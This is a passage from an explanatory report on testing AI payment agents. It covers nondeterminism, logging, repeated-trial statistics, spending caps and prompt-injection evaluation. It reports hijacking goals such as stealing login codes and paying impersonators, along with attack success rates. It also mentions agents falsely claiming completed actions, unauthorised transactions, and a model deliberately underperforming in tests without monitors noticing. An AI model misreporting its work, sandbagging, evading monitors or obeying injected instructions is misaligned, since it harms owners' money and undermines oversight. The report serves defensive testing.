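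Hardware can also change an agent's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared results at temperature zero across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that the outputs differed. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation, but it takes more memory and computing time.

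A single changed word becomes part of the context for every later token, so the two runs can become increasingly different. Models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to this, because a rounding difference near the start can change the whole line of reasoning.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

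All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Most of the 80 versions therefore diverged later, at other points where the most likely tokens were nearly tied.

The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The model, prompt and temperature had not changed, so this is strong evidence that the batch effect caused the variation in this set-up.

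Deterministic mode was slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 55 seconds in deterministic mode. A better kernel for one part of the calculation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 1.6 times the standard time. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels, so further work might reduce the time.

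### What serving software and providers offer in 2026

An owner who runs an open model can now switch on deterministic computation in the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's version, which builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta. That mode runs on recent hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and its developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. It also works above temperature zero if the user fixes the seed.

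These modes don't cover every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, every version of the vLLM and SGLang modes they tried had some mismatches, though a mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen word. vLLM's list includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so checking the list before relying on the mode is worthwhile. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's mode but slower than SGLang's.

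Estimates of the cost vary widely, and most come from developers of competing systems:

- *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant calculation reduced the amount of work a server could handle by up to 74 per cent.
- *LLM-42* (2026) gives a drop of 56 per cent when a single request in a batch needed determinism, because the slower kernels then processed the whole batch.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured existing deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, and their own system at 1.04 to 1.17 times.

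A company whose agent reads a few dozen invoices a day might accept even a tenfold delay, but a provider with millions of customers has much more reason to avoid it.

Customers of hosted models get weaker guarantees. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs and a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI says this configuration may change a few times a year, and that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed and fingerprint match. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its Azure cloud, calls some variation "not uncommon" even when both match, and warns that longer responses vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user points out that the company has marked it as deprecated in the older interface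 and left it out of the newer one.

### Output drift on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco, at IBM, tested five models on three kinds of financial work: answering questions about three banks' annual filings, summarising information for clients in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched.

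| Model | Filings, temperature 0 | Filings, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% |

The task made a large difference. Four of the five models wrote the same database query every time, even with some randomness, probably because a query can be worded in fewer ways than a prose answer.

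Khatchadourian and Franco's data do not establish that large models are inherently less consistent, although they conclude this and recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. They ran each model on only one service, so they could not separate the effect of the model from that of the software and hardware running it. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters by changing only the kernels, so size alone does not prevent consistency. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, so a small difference can affect more of the text that follows. A perfect score in 16 runs is still compatible with a true rate as low as 81 per cent.

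The character-by-character comparison does not distinguish a changed adjective from a changed payment amount. For an agent that makes payments, the contents of its tool calls matter more than its prose.

### How one word becomes a different payment

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared tool calls directly. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on the same 100 synthetic financial cases, with tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Across the cases with complete records, about 95 per cent of runs gave the most common decision for their case. Only 67 to 69 per cent used the most common sequence of tools, and 45 to 52 per cent also matched in what they sent to the tools and what they got back. With three runs per case, the lowest possible score on each measure is 33 per cent.

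In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 handled a record that lacked a security's identification code. In all three runs, it called the same four tools in the same order and passed the case to a person. But in one run it searched the history of earlier repairs with a phrase ending in "corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two, the phrase ended in "lookup" and the search returned a record of 50 similar cases. The agent happened to reach the same decision from different evidence.

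A payment can change in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for €480 of paper and €24 for delivery. The model writes a short note before it fills in the payment form, and at one point in that note two words are almost equally likely.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Note | "Pay the subtotal" | "Pay the total" |
| Amount in the form | 480.00 | 504.00 |
| Check against the order, with a limit of €504 | Passes | Passes |
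| Result | The supplier is still owed €24 | The bill is paid in full |

Once the model has written "subtotal", 480 becomes by far the most likely amount. The code that checks the payment accepts either amount because both are within the tolerance. A better form would have separate fields for goods and delivery and let ordinary code add them, so the model would no longer choose between the two words.

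The recipient can change too. An agent looking for a data service may search for "wheat prices" in one run and "grain prices" in another, find different sellers, and correctly copy a different address into the tool call each time.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, at temperature 1.0 and with tools that never changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details sent to them. Reassuringly, variation in the details did not predict failure, though variation in the sequence did. But many of those details were search phrases or the wording of messages, where several versions are equally good. An invoice usually has only one correct amount, so the result may not carry over to payments.

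Two findings suggest practical ways to reduce variation. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of the details was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones, so an owner can help by stating exactly what the agent should pay and when. Fixing the steps also seems to help. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, two small models reconciled financial records using the same four lookups in every case. In all 99 cases with complete records, they made exactly the same decisions and tool calls in each of eight runs.

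### Whether determinism would solve the problem

Full determinism would make incidents much easier to investigate. An engineer could rerun the context that led to a bad payment, remove one sentence from an email, and see whether the agent still makes the payment. With a model that varies, the engineer needs many runs both with and without the sentence. Determinism would also let an outsider with the same model and configuration verify a computation by repeating it and comparing the results bit by bit, which would expose a provider that had quietly substituted a cheaper model.

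Determinism would not make the payments correct. Qin and colleagues state that determinism, as they define it, does not guarantee correctness, and Khatchadourian notes that always giving the same wrong answer earns a perfect score for agreement. A deterministic agent that misreads a supplier's decimal comma would misread it on every invoice. In some of the banking tests in *DFAH-Bench*, models repeatedly gave the same wrong verdict on whether the rule allowed an action.

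A deterministic agent is also guaranteed to repeat itself only when the input is exactly the same. Even an extra comma makes a different input, for which determinism doesn't guarantee the same output. Yagubyan cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that superficial changes to a prompt's formatting can greatly change a model's performance. Two real invoices differ by far more than a comma, so a deterministic agent could still handle one correctly and the next one wrongly.

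Attackers would also benefit somewhat. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the model could be sure that an injection that works there will also work on the real agent, if the settings and the rest of the context are the same. Attackers rarely know the whole context, which limits this advantage. Randomness is a poor defence anyway, because attackers can keep trying, as Freysa's players did.

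*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also argues against treating determinism as a goal in itself. In a payment agent, a fixed answer can hide doubt. If a model gives one recipient a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent, an agent at temperature zero may name the first every time and appear certain. Repeated runs with random sampling would show that the two were almost equally likely. An owner could therefore use random runs to look for doubtful cases during testing and deterministic runs in operation.

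### What to log when exact replay is impossible

Most owners use hosted models and can't repeat a computation exactly. They can still reconstruct how a payment came about if the software saves enough information at the time.

| What to save | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The complete context for each model call, including recalled memory and tool descriptions | What the model had in front of it |
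| The model's name and version, any fingerprint, and the settings actually sent | Whether the provider or a framework changed something |
| The model's raw output, and the software's interpretation of it | Whether the model or the code that read its output made the mistake |
| Every tool call with its details, full result, time and any error | Whether a price, balance or search result had changed |
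| Each retry as a separate entry | Whether a later success hides an earlier failure |
| The payment rules in force, their verdict, any human approval and the signed transaction | Why the payment went through |

The model's raw output is worth logging because software can replace it. In the older experiments that Khatchadourian analysed, the program inserted a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the model's answer, and the logs did not show which decisions were defaults. Full results are worth logging, rather than only their hashes, because a hash (a short code calculated from the data) can show that a price changed but not what it was.

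The code that carries out the tool calls should write the log. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records still agreed perfectly with one another, because each had lost the same part. A check for missing required tools detected the damage in only half of them, because the other tasks didn't require any tools. Comparing the records with a separate one, written as each call finished, detected the damage in all 48.

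Linking the entries for each step also helps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with 44 records from agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were organised by stage and linked, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. With the same files in no particular order, the model found 43 per cent of the evidence, and the researchers could not replay any of the decisions.

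Those replays took the model's saved proposal and reran the ordinary code that had checked and authorised it, without running the model again. The owner of the invoice agent can do the same by running the saved form through the version of the payment code used that day. If the code produces the same payment, the owner can compare the form with the saved email to see whether the model misread the email. If it produces a different payment, the code, its settings or the supplier's record must have differed from what the log shows.

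## Testing an agent whose failures are random

Suppose an owner gives the invoice agent one test bill for €480, and the agent pays it correctly. An agent that gets such bills wrong one time in 20 would still have a 95 per cent chance of passing this test, because each run is one draw from the agent's distribution of possible actions. One pass shows that the agent can make the payment correctly, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. The owner has to run the test many times to estimate the failure rate.

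### A procedure for testing a payment agent

The test needs a definition of failure that ordinary code can check against the wallet's records. For the €480 bill, a run passes if the supplier received exactly one payment of €480, no other money left the account, and the approvals, spending limits and payee records are unchanged. The agent's closing message isn't evidence of a pass, because agents sometimes report things they haven't done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, includes a test of misleading statements at the end of programming tasks, such as false claims to have completed an action. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements more than four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such statements, so the rates don't describe normal use. Still, a test that relied on the agent's closing message would record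 some of those runs as passes.

An agent can still make a mistake that doesn't show in the final state of the account. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents by comparing the shop's database after each conversation with the one correct result. The paper notes that an agent could pass this check after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation. A payment test should therefore also search the log for required steps, such as a person's approval. It should wait for pending payments to settle before it reads the balance, since a duplicate may arrive late.

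The tester then uses the same model, settings, instructions, tools, stored memory and payment rules for every run. Software resets the memory and the simulated account before each run. If memory carries over from one run to the next, or someone improves the instructions partway through the test, the results no longer measure a single agent.

The scenarios need testing too. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was correct, ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and reviewed the tasks it rarely or never solved. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they later examined came from a typing error or an ambiguity in the instructions, so a person should read the failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

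Developers should choose the number of runs in advance. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 20 clean runs. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed test and tries again, the chance of at least one pass in three tests is 74 per cent, although the agent has not improved. For a similar reason, some scenarios should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the prompt. Once a developer has rewritten the instructions until the agent handles a particular invoice correctly, its success on that invoice is little evidence of how it will handle others.

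An agent needs to be tested again after any change of model, prompt, tool or setting. A newer model is not always safer. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in programming, and that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's robustness measure, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. The same setting can also make a model safer on one kind of task and less safe on another. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, reduced the share of successful attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent on programming tasks, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent when the model used a web browser.

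### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is *r* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*r*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Claude Opus 5.5 left its spending cap alone in all 20 runs of one Circle wallet scenario. That result puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 13.9 per cent. An agent that raised its cap in one run out of eight on average would still pass all 20 runs about 7 per cent of the time.

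| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

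When a test produces failures, the report should give a confidence interval as well as the failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash paid the impersonator in one of its 20 runs on Circle's wallet, a rate of 5 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 25 per cent. Small differences between versions can also be due to chance. In one of Anthropic's tests, the attack success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent after the company switched on an additional safeguard. The difference was one attempt out of 2,800, and Anthropic treats it as noise. A tester would need roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

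Software can do all 3,000 runs. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 38 cents per retail task for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, so 3,000 runs at those prices would cost about $1,830. That is reasonable for a company that pays thousands of invoices, but not for someone whose agent holds $50.

Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high. At that rate, an agent that pays 100 invoices a month would make about one error every ten months, but an agent that buys data a thousand times a day would make about one error a day.

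### Every try or any try

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each independent attempt works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 1 per cent, this gives 63 per cent over 100 attempts. The owner, by contrast, needs every payment to be right. If the agent handles each payment correctly with probability *s*, the chance of *k* correct payments in a row is *s*ᵏ. An agent that is right 98 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.98⁵⁰).

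Benchmarks have a measure for each case. Researchers who test programming models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. This makes sense if the programmer can run all *k* programs, discard the ones that fail and keep one that works. Nobody can do that with settled payments. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimates for that task are

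pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the runs, and in 56 of them all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 47 per cent. Since only two runs failed, any three include a success, and pass@3 is 100 per cent. The same ten runs could thus support a rather alarming score or a perfect one.

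In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was under 25 per cent. If it had had a 61 per cent chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate and have to run each task at least *k* times.

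Researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, reports it for τ-bench and for τ-trait, an extension with more varied customer behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says τ-bench suits consistency measurements because errors can build up over its long conversations. For a payment agent, the same calculation works with bank balances in place of the shop's database.

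### The hijacking test of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applied repeated trials to prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version of October 2024. The researchers chose five malicious goals:

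- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor login code to a stranger
- emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, at least one attempt succeeded in 80 per cent of cases on average. More than half of the cases in which the first attempt failed (23 of 43 percentage points) therefore succeeded on a later attempt. A tester who tried each attack only once would have counted these cases as safe.

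If every attempt had independently had a 57 per cent chance of success, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. A fifth did not, which suggests that some combinations of attack and task hardly ever work, however often the attacker repeats them.

The 57 per cent average also hides large differences between the goals, and CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately because the consequences differ so much. None of the five was a payment, but a stolen login code could let an attacker into a wallet. A test report on a payment agent should likewise give separate rates for late payments, wrong amounts, payments to strangers and changes to the spending limit. An average over all four would not show whether the failures were harmless delays or emptied accounts.

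Writing new attacks for this model raised the success rate more than repetition did. The researchers developed these attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. There they had a success rate of 81 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the best standard attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which include the simulated bank.

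### Success by number of attempts in 2026

By 2026, some developers were publishing attack success rates for more than one attempt. Many of these figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Its indirect prompt injection benchmark contains attacks from public competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends this approach for testing how well agents withstand attacks. The attackers' goals include unauthorised payments.

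Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks for the Claude Opus 5 system card. Earlier figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan test with particularly strong attacks, and from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. That card includes attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the single-attempt rate.

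| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

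Only the last three rows come from the same set of attacks, and even these aren't fully comparable. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

Models have clearly improved, but none of these reached an attack success rate of zero. More attempts raised the rate for every model, by a factor of ten for Opus 5. Someone who saw only the 0.2 per cent figure might wrongly conclude that an attacker gains little by trying again.

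The results depend on the attacks as much as on the model. Using 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, including some newer ones, OpenAI reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card gives 20.0 per cent for Sol. The difference is probably mostly due to the attacks, though the set-up may also have differed. Comparing Astra's 8.5 per cent with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent would therefore exaggerate or understate the gap by an unknown amount. Comparisons across unrelated tests are even less reliable. VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, because the first measures robustness against known attacks and the second measures how often attackers who adapt succeed.

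Gray Swan now runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which avoids some of these problems because one company tests all the models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, failing 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3 per cent of the time. This result matters to anyone who plans to give an open model control of a wallet.

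CAISI and the tracker count attempts differently. CAISI repeated one attack 25 times, so its increase came from the agent's randomness. The tracker counts 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, so its figure also reflects how varied the attacks are. An agent that always responded the same way to the same attack would show no increase in CAISI's test but could still show a large one in Gray Swan's.

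### When failures cluster

The formula predicted too many successes in every row of the table. It assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real failures tend to cluster in a few scenarios.

In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15, came from a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 per cent. If the successes had been distributed at random across the scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

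With the average rate, the formula gives an attacker an 8 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts. But an attacker who knows which scenario is weak has a chance of about 69 per cent, if attempts within it are independent. The formula therefore greatly underestimated the danger in the weak scenario, although it overestimated how many scenarios would fail.

Ordinary errors can cluster too. An invoice agent that is right 98 per cent of the time may make mistakes at random across all invoices, or it may misread every invoice from one supplier that writes amounts in an unusual way. In the second case, that supplier's customers would see a wrong payment every month, though most companies would never see one. A table of results by scenario shows which pattern the errors follow and helps in choosing a remedy, such as having a person handle that supplier's invoices.

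Clustering also means that 3,000 runs are worth less than they appear. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of repeats per scenario and ρ the correlation between results from the same scenario. With 30 scenarios, 100 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 runs carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. With 1,000 scenarios and three repeats of each, they are worth 2,500. Repeats reveal how consistently the agent handles one scenario, so a tester needs some of them, but beyond that it is usually better to add new scenarios.

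The same caution applies to a published success rate of zero. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, all ten attacks on Opus 5 failed in each of 129 browser scenarios. The upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.2 per cent if all 1,290 attempts are treated as independent, and 2.3 per cent if each scenario is counted once. The second figure is the more cautious one for a new scenario of the same kind.

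### What the scenarios leave out

A confidence limit applies only to situations like the ones in the test. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces, and for most models the most common kind was an unauthorised transaction. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions in the tasks were enough to cause these outcomes without an outside attacker. The confirmation policy in the table is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

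| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Applied to Astra's 4.3 per cent, the formula gives an 89 per cent chance of at least one unauthorised transaction in 50 tasks. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary payments, which are easier than the tasks OpenAI designed to cause trouble, but an owner can't assume that the real rate is close to zero. The results do show that the policy helped all four models, most of all the three older ones.

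For ordinary errors, the best evidence comes from the agent's real work. Each month, the owner can pick completed payments at random and have a bookkeeper check them against the invoices. If 300 randomly chosen payments are all correct, the error rate over that period was probably below 1 per cent. This sample reflects the agent's real mix of suppliers and amounts, which invented scenarios might not. However, the check happens too late to stop a wrong payment, and the sample may contain no attacks.

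A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced suspicions of being tested less often than its recent predecessors, but didn't know why. It also found signs in the model's internal activity that Opus 5 sometimes took a grader into account without writing so. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing. Neither company shows that its model is more careful with money during tests, so the size of any effect on payments is unknown. A tester can at least remove obvious clues, such as an account with no history or a recipient named "attacker". A company can also put a few fake invoices in the real mailbox, with its own accounts as the payees.

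### Typical inputs and the worst input

Suppose input *x* arrives with frequency *q*(*x*) and makes the agent fail with probability *f*(*x*). Random trials estimate the average failure rate,

Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

An attacker, by contrast, looks for the input with the highest *f*(*x*), however rare it is. If one email in a million contains a wording that makes the agent pay a stranger 90 per cent of the time, that wording adds less than one in a million to the average, and 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it can use it as often as they like.

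Freysa, the agent that guarded a prize fund, refused 481 messages before the next one emptied the fund. After those refusals, the formula for clean runs would have put the failure rate below 0.62 per cent. The formula did not apply because the players were learning from earlier messages rather than drawing theirs at random.

Adversarial testing imitates this search. It finds failures that fixed tests miss, as adaptive attackers showed when they broke 12 published defences. Much of this testing is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The company built it partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the common robustness tests. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect injections, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra had already been trained against this kind of attacker. The 8.5 per cent figure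 from Gray Swan's attacks is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar one.

An adversarial test can overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because the attacking program can practise on the exact scenarios and try hundreds of times, while a real attacker rarely knows the set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for an agent that reads private email, but less so for one that answers strangers on X and pays from a public address, because anyone can practise on it. In the programming tests, Anthropic's attacking program practised on earlier models and then transferred its attacks to Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might well exceed the 0.56 per cent success rate in those tests.

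### Which claims each method can support

A formal guarantee is an argument, sometimes checked by computer, that a certain outcome cannot happen as long as stated assumptions hold. It doesn't depend on sampling or searching. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system that, like CaMeL, tracks the flow of information to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically.

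| Method | Claim about the invoice agent that it could support | What would make the claim useless |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | "On invoices like last year's, fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments are wrong, with 95% confidence" | A new kind of invoice, a new version of the agent, or an attacker |
| Adversarial testing | "Three specialists with a copy of the system could not cause a wrong payment in two weeks" | A better or more patient attacker |
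| Formal guarantee | "Whatever the model writes, the code pays only accounts in the payee records" | A payment route that bypasses the code, or a false payee record |

These claims can't replace one another. Random trials can't show that an attacker will fail, however many the agent passes, and the guarantee in the last row doesn't prevent the agent from paying the right supplier twice. An adversarial test can prove that theft is possible, but if the specialists steal nothing in two weeks, the failure rate is still unknown because nobody knows what share of possible attacks they tried.

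Separating the model from ordinary code greatly reduces the amount of testing. If the code that checks payments is deterministic, a tester needs one run per amount, not 3,000, to learn whether it accepts €504.00 and rejects €504.01. Those results hold until someone changes the code or its settings. The tester can also replace the model with a short program that submits deliberately bad requests, such as a payment to a stranger's account, a negative amount, the same invoice twice, or a thousand small payments in a minute. If the code refuses all of them, it will do so however often the real model makes such requests. The tester then needs many runs of the model only for mistakes the code would let through, such as paying €480 when the supplier is owed €504.

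## Deciding how much money the agent may control

After testing an agent and setting up its controls, the owner has to decide how much money to give it. It is safer to start from the most an attacker could take if every attempt succeeded, and to use the failure rate measured in tests only for ordinary mistakes. That rate alone isn't enough to set the amount, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

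### The largest possible loss

Suppose an attacker controls everything the agent requests but can't change the spending cap. The earlier formula for how much a cap lets through then needs one addition, for payments in flight, which the software has signed but the cap has not yet counted:

*L* = min(*B*, *D* × *N* + *F*)

As before, *B* is the money in the wallet and *D* the cap per period. *N* is the number of periods in which the attacker can spend before somebody stops the agent, and *F* is the total in flight.

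With a cap of $500 a day that resets at midnight, and 48 hours until somebody stops the agent, the attacker can take $1,500 and not just $1,000:

| Time | Attacker takes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 23:55 | $500 | $500 |
| Tuesday | $500 | $1,000 |
| Wednesday, before 23:55 | $500 | $1,500 |

The owner stops the agent at 23:55 on Wednesday, exactly 48 hours after the theft began. A rolling 24-hour cap would have limited the loss to $1,000.

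If the wallet counts a payment only when it settles, signed payments that haven't settled add to the limit. With $60 in outstanding x402 authorizations, the limit becomes $1,560. Switching off the agent doesn't cancel these authorizations, because anyone who holds one can submit it until it expires.

*B* is the easiest of these numbers to control. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, advises readers of Kiplinger to set up a separate checking account with a limited balance for the agent. The balance doesn't limit losses if the account refills automatically or allows an overdraft. An owner with several agents also has to add up their possible losses, since one malicious page could reach them all.

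The formula also works in reverse. Suppose the company with the invoice agent pays about 100 invoices a month, averaging €200, and could lose €5,000 without serious trouble. Staff respond to alarms at once between 9:00 and 18:00 on weekdays, but nobody looks at other times. A theft that starts on Friday evening can therefore continue until Monday morning, which gives the attacker four daily allowances. If one €480 invoice may be in flight, the cap should be at most

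*D* = (5,000 − 480) / 4 = €1,130

This is just above the €1,000 or so that the company pays on an average working day. Few suppliers need their money on a Sunday, so the payment code could block all payments at weekends and until 9:00 on Monday. The worst case would then be a weeknight, which spans two calendar days, and the cap could rise to €2,260 with the same maximum loss.

### The expected cost of ordinary errors

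Ordinary errors do have a rate that the owner can estimate. If the agent makes *n* payments a month, and error *i* has probability *r*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ on average after any recovery, then

expected cost = *n* × Σ *r*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

For *r*ᵢ, the owner should use the upper confidence limit from testing, since an error that never appeared in the tests may still happen. With invented costs, the calculation for 100 invoices might look like this:

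| Error | Highest plausible rate | Average cost | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount to the right supplier | 1% | €15 | €15 |
| Same invoice paid twice | 0.3% | €50 | €15 |
| Payment to the wrong known supplier | 0.3% | €80 | €24 |

The total is €54 a month. If the agent saves a bookkeeper five hours at €20 an hour, it is worth having despite its errors.

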